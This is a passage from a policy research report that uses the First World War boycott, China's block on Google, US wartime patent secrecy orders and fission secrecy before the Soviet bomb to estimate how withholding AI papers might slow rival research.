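Scientists in exposed fields might have published less for other reasons, such as grief, military work or death. Iaria and colleagues controlled for combat on a country's territory and for its military and civilian deaths. They also matched more than 6,500 obituaries to their sample and found that scientists who had relied on foreign frontier work did not die at a higher rate. Leaving out chemists made no real difference to the results. Neither did counting only papers in journals from the author's own camp, which addresses the possibility that enemy editors were rejecting papers.

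Before the war, the exposed fields had been gaining on the others, so the result is a reversal of the earlier trend. The same change appears within the United States, where there was no fighting, but with only 11 fields to compare, it falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

The evidence that losing foreign frontier research reduces scientists' output is stronger than the evidence on how the harm grows with the size of the cut. Wartime shipping and cancelled meetings also disrupted contact between allies, though much less than between enemies. Scientists who had relied on frontier work from allied countries lost about half as much output as those who had relied on enemy work, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss at all. It is also too imprecise to show that losing enemy research did more harm, at least for the top 1%.

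#### How long a delay, and for whom

The estimates are in papers per year, so they do not directly show how long research abroad would be delayed. If output tracks progress, a field working at 70% of its former pace needs almost three years to do what would have taken two. The exposed scientists still had not caught up with the others by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

The boycott also harmed the scientists who organised it. In an article for the London School of Economics, Iaria and colleagues reported that output fell on both sides, and that citations fell somewhat more for Allied scientists than for those of the Central Powers. This differs from the loss at home described in section 1, because the Allied scientists lost access to the other side's work, not their own. A country whose restriction provoked a similar one in return would bear both losses.

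### Chinese researchers after Google

More recently, researchers in China lost their main tool for finding foreign papers, though the papers stayed online. Google had about 40% of the Chinese search market at the end of 2009. In January 2010 it announced that it would stop censoring its results in China, and by mid-2010 some of its main services were no longer available on the mainland. On 1 June 2014 the Chinese government blocked the search engine and all its affiliated services.

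*Shadow of the great firewall* (Zheng and Wang, 2020) compares inventors in China with inventors of similar patents in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, before and after China blocked Google in 2014. The data are applications to the US patent office. After the block, Chinese inventors began to draw on knowledge closer to what they already knew, and the economic value of their inventions fell by about 8%, or $57,000 each, relative to the comparison group. The effects were smaller for inventors with many collaborators and larger for those in fields close to science.

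The inventors lost a way of finding knowledge, but Zheng and Wang stress that the knowledge itself was still available online. They argue that a good search engine leads people to unfamiliar work they would not have known to ask for. The online appendix to another study describes searches for the number of an American patent. Google returned pages about the patent, while Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, returned a parcel-tracking result on one occasion and a currency conversion on another.

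*Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, by Kong, Lin and colleagues, examines Google's 2010 withdrawal from China. It compares Chinese firms that had cited foreign patents before Google left with firms that had not, much as Iaria and colleagues compared fields. The firms that relied on foreign knowledge produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards, and the effect lasted. In a version of the analysis that counts the period after the withdrawal from 2012, they filed roughly 30% fewer patents than the comparison suggests they would have filed had Google stayed. Some of this drop may be a statistical artefact. A firm must already be patenting to cite a foreign patent, so the method tends to select firms during unusually productive periods, and their patenting would probably have slowed anyway.

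*Information accessibility and knowledge creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024) compares 1,141 academic economists in mainland China with 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Economists need little equipment and depend heavily on reading. After Google withdrew in 2010, the mainland economists' output fell by 28% relative to the others, with credit for joint papers divided among co-authors, and citations to their work fell by 30%. Economists with foreign co-authors lost 20% of their output. The quarter whose earlier papers had been cited most lost 39.5%, against 20% for the bottom quarter, so here too the best researchers lost the most. Working at an elite university did not reduce the loss.

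A fall of 28% seems too large for the loss of a search engine that was still partly available. The drop also appeared in 2011, which is early given that economics journals often take a year or more to accept a paper. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that the loss delayed authors who were revising nearly finished papers. That is possible, but any other change around 2010 that affected economists in mainland China but not those in Hong Kong or Taiwan would produce the same pattern. The sample is also narrow, because it includes only economists who stayed in one place and published both before and after 2010. The two studies of Google's withdrawal disagree on whether the effects were larger in regions with additional local web filters. Kong and colleagues found that they were, while Hussinger and Palladini found no difference.

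The economists' losses faded over the following years, unlike the lasting damage after 1914. They could still go directly to journal websites and still had their contacts abroad.

### A blocked reader and a withheld paper

China's block on Google made papers harder to find for researchers in China, while researchers elsewhere could still find them. The policy therefore harmed researchers in the country that imposed it. A restriction on publication instead keeps results from readers everywhere, including those at home and in friendly countries, but it covers only work from laboratories in the country that imposes it.

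A Chinese economist who could not find a paper could ask a co-author in London to send it. If an American laboratory never publishes a method, the co-author doesn't have it either, and only people who have worked on the method are worth asking. Foreign collaborators would therefore help less with a withheld paper than they did in the Google studies, and independent rediscovery would matter more.

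The First World War, like China's loss of Google, mostly cut researchers off from published work. German biochemists kept publishing, and their journals still reached Harvard, though late. Neither episode shows what happens when a result is never published. The patents that the US government kept secret in the Second World War are a closer match for that case.

### What carries over to AI

The First World War and China's loss of Google each disrupted access to almost all foreign work at once. After 1914, American biochemists lost timely access to nearly all German biochemistry, as well as the congresses, visits and conversations that had helped them judge which papers mattered. If the United States restricted its AI papers today, researchers in Beijing could still read Chinese, European and Canadian work the day it appeared, read older American papers, and study American products.

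If the harm is proportional to the share of references lost, the estimates can give a rough idea of its scale. The share of frontier references that came from the enemy camp was 26 percentage points higher for American biochemists than for biologists, and the biochemists lost about 30% of their output, or a little over 1% per point. In section 2's example, Chinese researchers missed fewer than 2 of every 100 references when the United States withheld a tenth of its papers at random, and 8 or 9 when it withheld the most important tenth. If the same shares hold for frontier work, the first restriction would reduce their output by about 2% and the second by about 10%. Both losses would double if none of the withheld papers had published equivalents elsewhere.

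These figures could overstate or understate the effect of restricting AI papers. The war also ended personal contact, which a rule about papers would not, so the figures are probably too high in that respect. But they may be too low because the wartime cut was incomplete, and scientists still cited enemy work about half as much as before. AI also moves faster than chemistry did in 1920. Harvard's readers of the *Zeitschrift* faced a delay of 100 days in the early 1920s, which is a long time in a field where researchers expect to read a paper on the day it is posted.

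The neutral countries offer some evidence on publication in a third country, one of the routes from section 1. Swiss, Dutch and Scandinavian scientists cited both camps throughout the war, so knowledge from each side reached people whom the other side could read and meet. This did not make up for the break, but the route was slower then. A Dutch scientist who had learned of a German result had to write about it, and the journal then had to cross a sea in wartime. Today a group in Toronto or Paris that reproduces an American result can post it online for everyone the same afternoon. Reproducing a result that its discoverers have not described is harder, and the neutral scientists seldom had to do that because they could read the original.

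The importance of the top 1% of papers strengthens the case for restricting publication, since it suggests that withholding a few papers could do most of the harm to research abroad. But Iaria and colleagues identified that 1% from about a century of citations, which officials would not have when deciding what to withhold.

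## Secret patents in the United States, 1940 to 1945

During the Second World War, the American government used secrecy orders to stop thousands of inventions from being published. It issued the orders through the patent system, which normally gives inventors a temporary monopoly in exchange for describing their inventions in public. The Patent Office lifted nearly all the orders on a single day in 1945, so researchers can measure some of the loss that secrecy caused in the United States. There is much less evidence about delays to research abroad.

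### How an order was made

On 1 July 1940, before the United States entered the war, Congress revived a First World War law that let the Patent Office withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) reconstructed the procedure from government archives. Examiners forwarded applications they thought concerned national defence to the Patent Office War Division. There, staff from four agencies could review them: the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran the main wartime research contracts. One reviewer said he asked whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the information could be useful to the enemy.

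If any one agency recommended secrecy, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order and sent the applicant a standard letter forbidding disclosure. Applicants could not appeal the order. An applicant who disobeyed could lose the patent rights and, from 1941, faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. That year Congress also barred inventors from filing for patents abroad on American inventions without permission, even if they had received no secrecy order. An applicant could offer an invention to the government, but could claim payment for its use only after receiving a patent.

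Lifting an order was harder because all four agencies had to agree, which took two to six months. One official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the order in place. The agencies could lift an order if they found that the enemy already had comparable technology, but only 311 of the 4,837 orders listed in OSRD's files are marked as lifted.

By 14 June 1945 the Patent Office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in 25 of the patents filed during the war. The share was much higher in some fields. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, officials had ordered secrecy for 45% in cryptography, 38% in radar and 29% in synthetic resins and rubber. On 30 August 1945 the commissioner of patents cancelled the orders, effective 30 November, except those an agency asked to keep. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the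 year, most of them on nuclear energy.

### Comparing long secrecy with short secrecy

Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions. Secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Gross used the mass lifting to get around this problem. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years by November 1945, and one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months. If long secrecy does lasting harm, the early secret patents should compare worse with other patents of their own year than the late ones do:

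effect of long secrecy = (secret − not secret, filed in 1940) − (secret − not secret, filed in 1945)

Gross checked whether any later patent had cited each invention by 1979. Examiners added most citations in that period, so a citation shows only that someone later made a closely related invention. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project, which stayed secret for much longer.

The table shows his estimates by filing year. The second column gives the extra time that secret applications took to become patents. The third covers only patents from owners without OSRD contracts, and compares the secret ones with those that officials had reviewed but decided not to make secret.

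| Year filed | Extra wait for a patent | Difference in the chance of ever being cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | −6.5 points |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | −3.9 points |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | −1.7 points |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +2.1 points |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +0.4 points |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +6.4 points |

Secret patents from 1945 were more likely to be cited than the comparison patents, presumably because officials had picked the better inventions. Those from 1940, which stayed secret longer, were less likely to be cited than the comparison patents, although officials had picked them in the same way. The difference between these two gaps, about 13 percentage points, is the effect of long secrecy. This is a large effect given that about 86% of all patents in the sample were cited at least once. The estimates for single years are imprecise, and only those for 1943 and 1945 differ clearly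 from 1940.

There is little sign that officials became more selective during the war. They made about 25% of the applications they reviewed secret in 1941 and about 40% in 1945, which suggests that their standards may have loosened. If they had become more selective, the later secret patents would have covered better inventions to begin with, and the comparison would be invalid.

#### A missing generation of inventions

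The missing citations are concentrated among patents filed three or four years after the original application. Later inventors were about as likely to build on an invention kept secret for years as on one kept secret for months. The secret inventions were therefore not permanently forgotten, but some improvements that would normally have followed soon after never appeared.

The effect is clearest for whether an invention received one or two citations. Gross found no detectable effect on the chance of receiving four or more, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. So there is no firm evidence that secrecy reduced the number of inventions that many others built on. After 1914, by contrast, most of the harm to research came from losing access to the most important foreign papers.

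Gross also found no effect for OSRD's contractors, who owned 60% to 80% of the secret patents. When he analysed all secret patents together, the effect was only 3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Contractors could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. This fits the idea in section 1 that a government can reduce the loss at home by sharing withheld work with cleared researchers. But many contractors, such as Bell Labs and General Electric, were large companies with their own laboratories, so their size may account for some of the difference.

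### Firms that moved out of secret fields

Secrecy orders also affected what firms chose to work on. For each firm and field of technology, Gross calculated the share of wartime patent applications that officials had made secret. He then compared the firm's chance of patenting in that field after the war with its chance in the early 1930s. Raising the secret share from nearly zero to 100% lowered that chance by 27 percentage points in 1946–50, 30 points in 1951–55 and 25 points in 1956–60. For firms without OSRD contracts, the chance fell by 40, 38 and 26 points in those periods, while firms with contracts showed no decline. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, it fell by 67, 65 and 40 points.

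Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts that this was the main response, because larger firms, which usually find it easier to rely on trade secrets, changed their patenting less. The result may also come from how the secret share is measured. The sample includes only firms with at least one secrecy order in the field, so a firm that filed a single application there during the war has a secret share of 100%. Some of those firms may already have been leaving the field. Gross's method allows for lasting differences between firms, but not for a decline that began during the war.

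#### Delayed sales

A firm under a secrecy order might also be unable to sell its invention, because selling a product can disclose the invention. Gross tested this with the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. He took 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945, of which 45 came from secret patents. None of those 45 terms appeared in the 1944 catalogue and only one appeared in the 1946 catalogue, while about one in ten of the other terms did. By 1955 the two groups appeared at similar rates, 13% and 15%.

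The finding depends on a small sample. If terms from secret patents had appeared as often as the others, the 1944 catalogue would have contained about four of them. Most of the difference comes from terms in other companies' patents, so Du Pont may have been unable to license or buy those inventions, rather than holding back its own.

Vannevar Bush, who directed OSRD, reported that its contractors worried that foreign companies would reach the world market first. National Cash Register risked losing its British rights to an invention because the American secrecy order prevented it from pursuing the patent there.

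Gross could not establish how much the programme harmed the country as a whole. Patenting in the most affected fields grew faster than in other fields both before and after the war. It dipped between 1946 and 1948, but either secrecy or the end of military research could explain the dip.

### Did the inventions stay hidden?

Gross tested whether the orders kept inventions out of public view by tracing new technical words. He identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945. Nearly 100 of them, including "radar" and "penicillin", came from secret patents. He then counted how often each stem appeared every year from 1935 to 1955 in the full text of other patents and in books that Google has scanned.

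Until 1945, writers used words from secret patents about as often as other new words. That year, use of the words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least a decade. In the scanned books, their use rose by about 0.4 per million words more than the use of other new words, which rose by about 0.06. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret showed no similar jump in the books. Gross concludes that the policy kept sensitive technology out of public view until the orders ended.

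The timing supports him, but other causes are possible. The government also classified much of its own military research, so the words might have stayed rare even without patent orders. Public interest in radar and penicillin would probably have grown after the war anyway.

Gross's test shows that the content of secret patents stayed largely out of public view, but not that secrecy slowed Germany or Japan. If German engineers had invented the same device themselves or obtained it through a spy, that would not appear in American patents or Google's books. Measuring any delay abroad would require records of when and how German and Japanese laboratories reached the same results.

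### Secrecy orders since 1951

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the system permanent. It limited each order to one year, though agencies can renew orders without limit, and gave applicants a right of appeal. The Patent Office has issued orders ever since, including one to a cryptography inventor in 1978.

USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three kinds of secrecy order. The mildest lets the applicant file in certain foreign countries and use the technical data as widely as export law allows. Another requires classified material in the application to be handled like any other classified material. A general order covers all other cases.

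Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, up from 5,915 in 2020. The Federation reported an earlier high of 5,909 in 1993. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the orders, gives 6,543 for fiscal 2025. The office issued 356 new orders in 2024, up from 45 in 2020, and 145 of them were the mildest kind. The Navy and Air Force requested most of them. The figures don't show how many concern AI.

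Secrecy orders are still much rarer than they were during the war. Squires (2026), testifying to Congress for the Patent Office, reported about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than in fiscal 2024. The 2024 orders therefore affected about one application in 1,300.

#### A study of modern orders

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they looked at the older patents that each secret invention built on. They compared 505 of these with 1,244 similar patents that non-secret inventions built on. Both groups were cited equally often before the secrecy order. If a secret invention would otherwise have led others to make further improvements, the older patents it built on should be cited less after the order.

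While the orders were in force, the predecessors of secret inventions received about 1.35 fewer citations each, or 41% of the sample average. The estimated fall was 29% under a different statistical model. The gap kept growing after the secret patents were published, and reached about 2.5 citations five years later. As a check, de Rassenfosse and colleagues looked at orders that lasted less than a year and found no effect. Such short orders should have had no effect, because the office did not then publish applications before granting them, which usually took more than a year.

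As in Gross's study, outsiders lost more. Citations fell by 0.9 among patent owners without Defense Department research contracts and by 0.6 among those with them. The fall was clear only for inventors more than 500 kilometres away. Those nearby may have learned about related work in other ways or been working on the same problems. Foreign researchers are usually farther away still, so they might depend even more on publication. But de Rassenfosse and colleagues did not count foreign citations, so they measured only the loss within the United States.

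Publishing patent applications earlier seems to have had the opposite effect. In 2000 the United States began publishing them 18 months after filing. An article for CEPR, a network of economists, reports that patenting and research spending then rose. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, fearing that it would stifle invention.

The act would give the government only limited control over AI research because it applies to patent applications, not to papers. A laboratory that never applies for a patent cannot receive a secrecy order, so frequent orders on AI inventions might persuade firms to stop patenting them. Officials who discussed a peacetime programme in August 1945 had the same worry, that it would lead inventors to hide their work.

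## Nuclear fission: withheld papers and the Soviet bomb

Historians have little evidence of how secrecy under the patent orders of the Second World War affected rivals abroad. They have much more for nuclear fission, because they have read the papers of the German and Soviet scientists from whom Americans withheld results. Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, when a neutron strikes it. Scientists in Germany discovered it in December 1938. If each split frees more than one neutron, these can split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which could drive a reactor or a bomb.

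### The campaign for silence in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, feared such a bomb years before anyone knew how to make one. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to keep fission research out of the journals. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the fission group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing if fission released neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised the idea with him. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days after Szilard did and didn't mention secrecy.

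In March the Paris group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing independently and, at Szilard's urging, had asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. The number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible, was still unpublished.

At the end of March Szilard and his friends proposed a fuller scheme. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Authors would also send the manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

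Joliot-Curie first replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, and then that he would publish. His group had read an American press report that seemed to give away the main result, but the report concerned a side effect that could not sustain a chain reaction. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*. According to Weart, the French also refused because they disliked secrecy on principle, needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and expected private copies of withheld papers to reach Germany.

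On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper led a British physicist to warn his government, and in Germany two groups of scientists wrote to the authorities. A week later the *New York Times* ran a headline, quoted in Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, saying that a bit of uranium "could wreck New York".

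Withholding the neutron counts was probably the best chance to delay research abroad through secrecy, because only the Paris and Columbia groups were then measuring how many neutrons fission releases. But German physicists already knew about fission and could have made the measurement themselves.

### American physicists censor themselves

After war broke out in September 1939, French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission, but publication continued almost unhindered in the neutral United States and Soviet Union. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his paper on reactors and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they did not yet have established reputations. The US government left any censorship to the physicists.

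In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, asked Szilard whether he should publish a paper on uranium-238, the common form of uranium. Turner predicted that neutrons in a reactor would turn it into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This was plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb. Turner agreed to delay the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process, the production of neptunium. They hadn't recognised its importance because they didn't see its connection with fission.

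Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a review committee. Editors agreed to send him papers related to fission, and his committee decided which to print and which to circulate only among a limited number of researchers. Within weeks the committee had brought all American fission research under censorship, without government involvement and well before the country entered the war. Breit planned to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates. The *Physical Review* printed many of them after the war, including those on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024).

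This arrangement limited the loss at home, because the physicists who most needed the results could still read them. It helped foreign allies less. French physicists who fled to Britain in 1940 had already decided against carbon as a reactor material, and the British followed them. Weart suggests that an unpublished American measurement could have changed their minds.

### Did silence mislead Germany?

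That measurement is also the basis of the claim that secrecy slowed the German programme. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is a convenient moderator. Heavy water also works, but it was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. The German programme chose heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart thought publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

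Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reanalysed the Heidelberg experiment and reached a different conclusion. Bothe and Jensen had placed a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite made by Siemens and measured how far the neutrons spread. They then used a standard formula:

absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × scattering × L²)

Here N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, and L, the diffusion length, measures how far neutrons travel before an atom absorbs them. Absorption and scattering are cross sections, which express how likely an atom is to capture or deflect a neutron. With L at 36 centimetres, the absorption came to 9.2 millibarns, the unit for cross sections. Bothe and Jensen burned some of the graphite, found that the ash accounted for 1.7, and attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself. The physicist Werner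 Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns, and another German theorist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8.

Bothe and Jensen had used too low a value for scattering, which made their figure for absorption about a fifth too high. The Americans made almost the same mistake. The larger problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few atoms per million ruin graphite for a reactor. Some of the boron escapes when graphite burns, so tests of the ash had missed it. That same month Fermi found less boron in his ash than he expected. Szilard suspected that the boron was evaporating, but a physicist at an American graphite manufacturer told him it wasn't worth pursuing.

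German scientists did find the boron impurity. In spring 1941 Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen measured about seven boron atoms per million in the Siemens graphite. An army review of February 1942 acknowledged small boron impurities but judged purer carbon "practically impossible to produce". Park and colleagues think this judgment was reasonable. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, had stopped in January 1940, and Germany was short of coke for steel.

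The American measurement was less of an advantage than it seems, and withholding it probably caused little delay. Fermi's 1940 value of 3.0 millibarns was close to the modern one of about 3.2, but that was probably due to experimental errors, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. American physicists also considered other moderators until they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. They then got the highest wartime priority for producing graphite. If Bothe had read Fermi's number, he might have suspected impurities sooner, but he would still have needed purer graphite.

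German secrecy may have done as much harm. The army sent reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. If he had combined that result with the better scattering value he was using by 1944, he could have calculated 5.0 millibarns for pure carbon, almost exactly the American figure.

The programme was also small. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, cites an estimate that it involved about 1,000 people in all. The army gave up control of the programme in 1942 because the work would not immediately affect the war.

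### What Flyorov inferred from the missing papers

Soviet physicists had relied heavily on foreign publications. In a letter of February 1941, the physicist Maslov urged the defence commissar to pursue military uses of atomic energy on the basis of recent research, most of it published abroad. Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, using a method that the physicist Rudolf Peierls had published in a Cambridge journal. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish it. The German invasion of June 1941 halted most of the Soviet work.

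In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving as an army lieutenant, looked through foreign journals for new work on fission. According to Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years. He concluded that those countries must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. The review committee had kept American findings out of the journals, but readers could see that papers on fission were no longer appearing.

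Flyorov's letter may not have caused the decision that followed, because Soviet intelligence had better evidence. In October 1941 a spy had delivered a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. According to Holloway, the Soviet government took no action, partly because German troops were approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Holloway links the directive Stalin signed on 28 September 1942 to other information, about German work. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* reports that the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence confirmed that Western countries were working on a bomb.

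Even so, the missing papers were useful evidence. A spy's report could be planted, whereas any physicist with access to a library could check that the articles had stopped. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but it is hard to hide that a busy field has stopped publishing its main results. Noticing this required knowing the field well, and the rivals who did were the ones most able to use the withheld results.

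### Spies and the Smyth Report

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, first saw the British report in late 1942 and judged a bomb much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Spies later supplied about 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of the spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, provided the design of the plutonium bomb. The second source reassured Soviet leaders that the design was not disinformation.

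Kurchatov could not tell most colleagues where his information came from. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in meetings, and the physicists then did the research themselves. This repeated some work, but it trained the people who would have to build the bomb.

Despite having the stolen information, the Soviet Union did not start a large programme until the Americans used the bomb. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for only another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority.

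By then the United States had published much of the general science and engineering itself. On 11 August it released the Smyth Report, an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, drawing on the historian Alex Wellerstein, gives three reasons for the release. Officials believed that a democratic public should know about the project, they expected the Soviets to obtain most of the information anyway, and they wanted a clear line between what former employees could and could not discuss.

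Soviet scientists and engineers used a Russian translation of the report as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for thousands of new engineers. The historian Michael Gordin notes that it revealed the scale of the American effort and hinted at which methods worked. Its omissions hinted at which methods probably didn't work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the technical details were the important secrets. His critics thought the general outline would save the Soviets more time, and Gordin considers them more right than wrong. Publishing a broad account of a successful method can help a rival even without the details, because the rival no longer has to try every alternative.

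### Know-how that documents did not carry

The Smyth Report omitted implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a metal core until a chain reaction starts. Fuchs had given the Soviets a detailed diagram and description of it in June 1945, yet they didn't test their first bomb until four years later. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that such documents are not enough, because designing and building a weapon also depends on tacit knowledge. Their article appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

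They interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. Designers had computer models of up to a million lines of code, but said these only approximated an explosion. Predicting a test's yield to within 25% counted as "pretty good". Knowing which parts of a model to trust took experience, and a new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design and found that he couldn't.

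They also cite the later national programmes as evidence. When Khariton asked for 70 people to start the Soviet weapons laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He recalled that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work. Casting large, uniform explosives and setting them off simultaneously was especially difficult.

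Britain began with more help. About twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and they wrote a manual from memory after an American law ended the collaboration in 1946. Copying the bomb still took five years, longer than making the original. The British changed the design twice and filled gaps between the explosive blocks with adhesive tape. In 1944 they had planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by early 1952 the programme had over 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers.

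These comparisons exaggerate the effect of missing know-how, because much of the time went into producing plutonium. Britain also had fewer resources than the United States and had left its experimental data behind. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the designers they interviewed had an interest in stressing their own judgment, since some were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. Each later country's first test also seems to have succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument.

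A simpler bomb may require less experience. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take short cuts could assemble a crude device fairly quickly. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts a secret American project of the 1960s in which young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb from unclassified sources. But they did not have to produce plutonium or build a working weapon. The need for tacit knowledge probably lengthened the Soviet and British delays without being enough to prevent either bomb.

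### How uranium set the Soviet timetable

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Holloway emphasises that the timetable depended heavily on uranium. In August 1945 Soviet leaders didn't know where they would get enough. The United States had ore from the Belgian Congo, and in December 1945 Groves claimed to control about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the part of Germany their army occupied.

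By 1951 the project involved over 600,000 people. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, and more than 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium employed about 100,000. Americans thought the Soviets had built the bomb quickly, but Kurchatov had originally promised it for 1947. One setback was a year-long shutdown of the first plutonium reactor.

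Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without intelligence from spies, though more slowly. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that they could have done so within a few years. We can roughly check this against the uranium programme. A simpler weapon, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, did not need the stolen implosion design, but the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Without the design, its first bomb might therefore have come about two years later than it did. The delay would have been shorter if Soviet scientists had worked out implosion themselves. It could have been longer without the spies' information on enrichment and plutonium production.

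A single find of uranium saved a comparable amount of time. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague discovered 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that it brought the first experimental reactor forward by a year, though not necessarily the bomb.

Material and information could partly substitute for each other. The Western allies had bought up most of the high-grade uranium ore, and enriching uranium from what remained would have been slow and expensive. The leaked implosion design let the Soviets use plutonium instead, so the leak also weakened the controls on uranium. If compute is a similar bottleneck for AI, withholding a method that saves compute would most affect a rival that is short of it.

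The shortage also limited what Soviet leaders could do after Flyorov noticed in 1942 that papers were missing from the journals. A spy had already delivered the British report, but the Soviets still needed until 1949 to find the ore, build the reactors and make enough plutonium for one bomb.

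## Cryptography: secret discoveries and their rediscovery

The Soviet bomb project had to wait for uranium, so it is hard to say how much secrecy alone delayed it. Discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics of protecting messages, require few physical materials. In the 1970s, government agencies and university researchers worked on the same problems without sharing results. Some people who had worked in secret later released dated accounts, so historians can count the years between a secret discovery and its public rediscovery.

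### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for instance by sending a courier. Public-key cryptography removes that step. Each person publishes one key and keeps a second one private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. This works because some calculations are easy to do and very hard to undo. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly but may take impractically long to recover them from the product. The technique now keeps messages and web browsing private, but *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) points out that it depends on mathematical assumptions.

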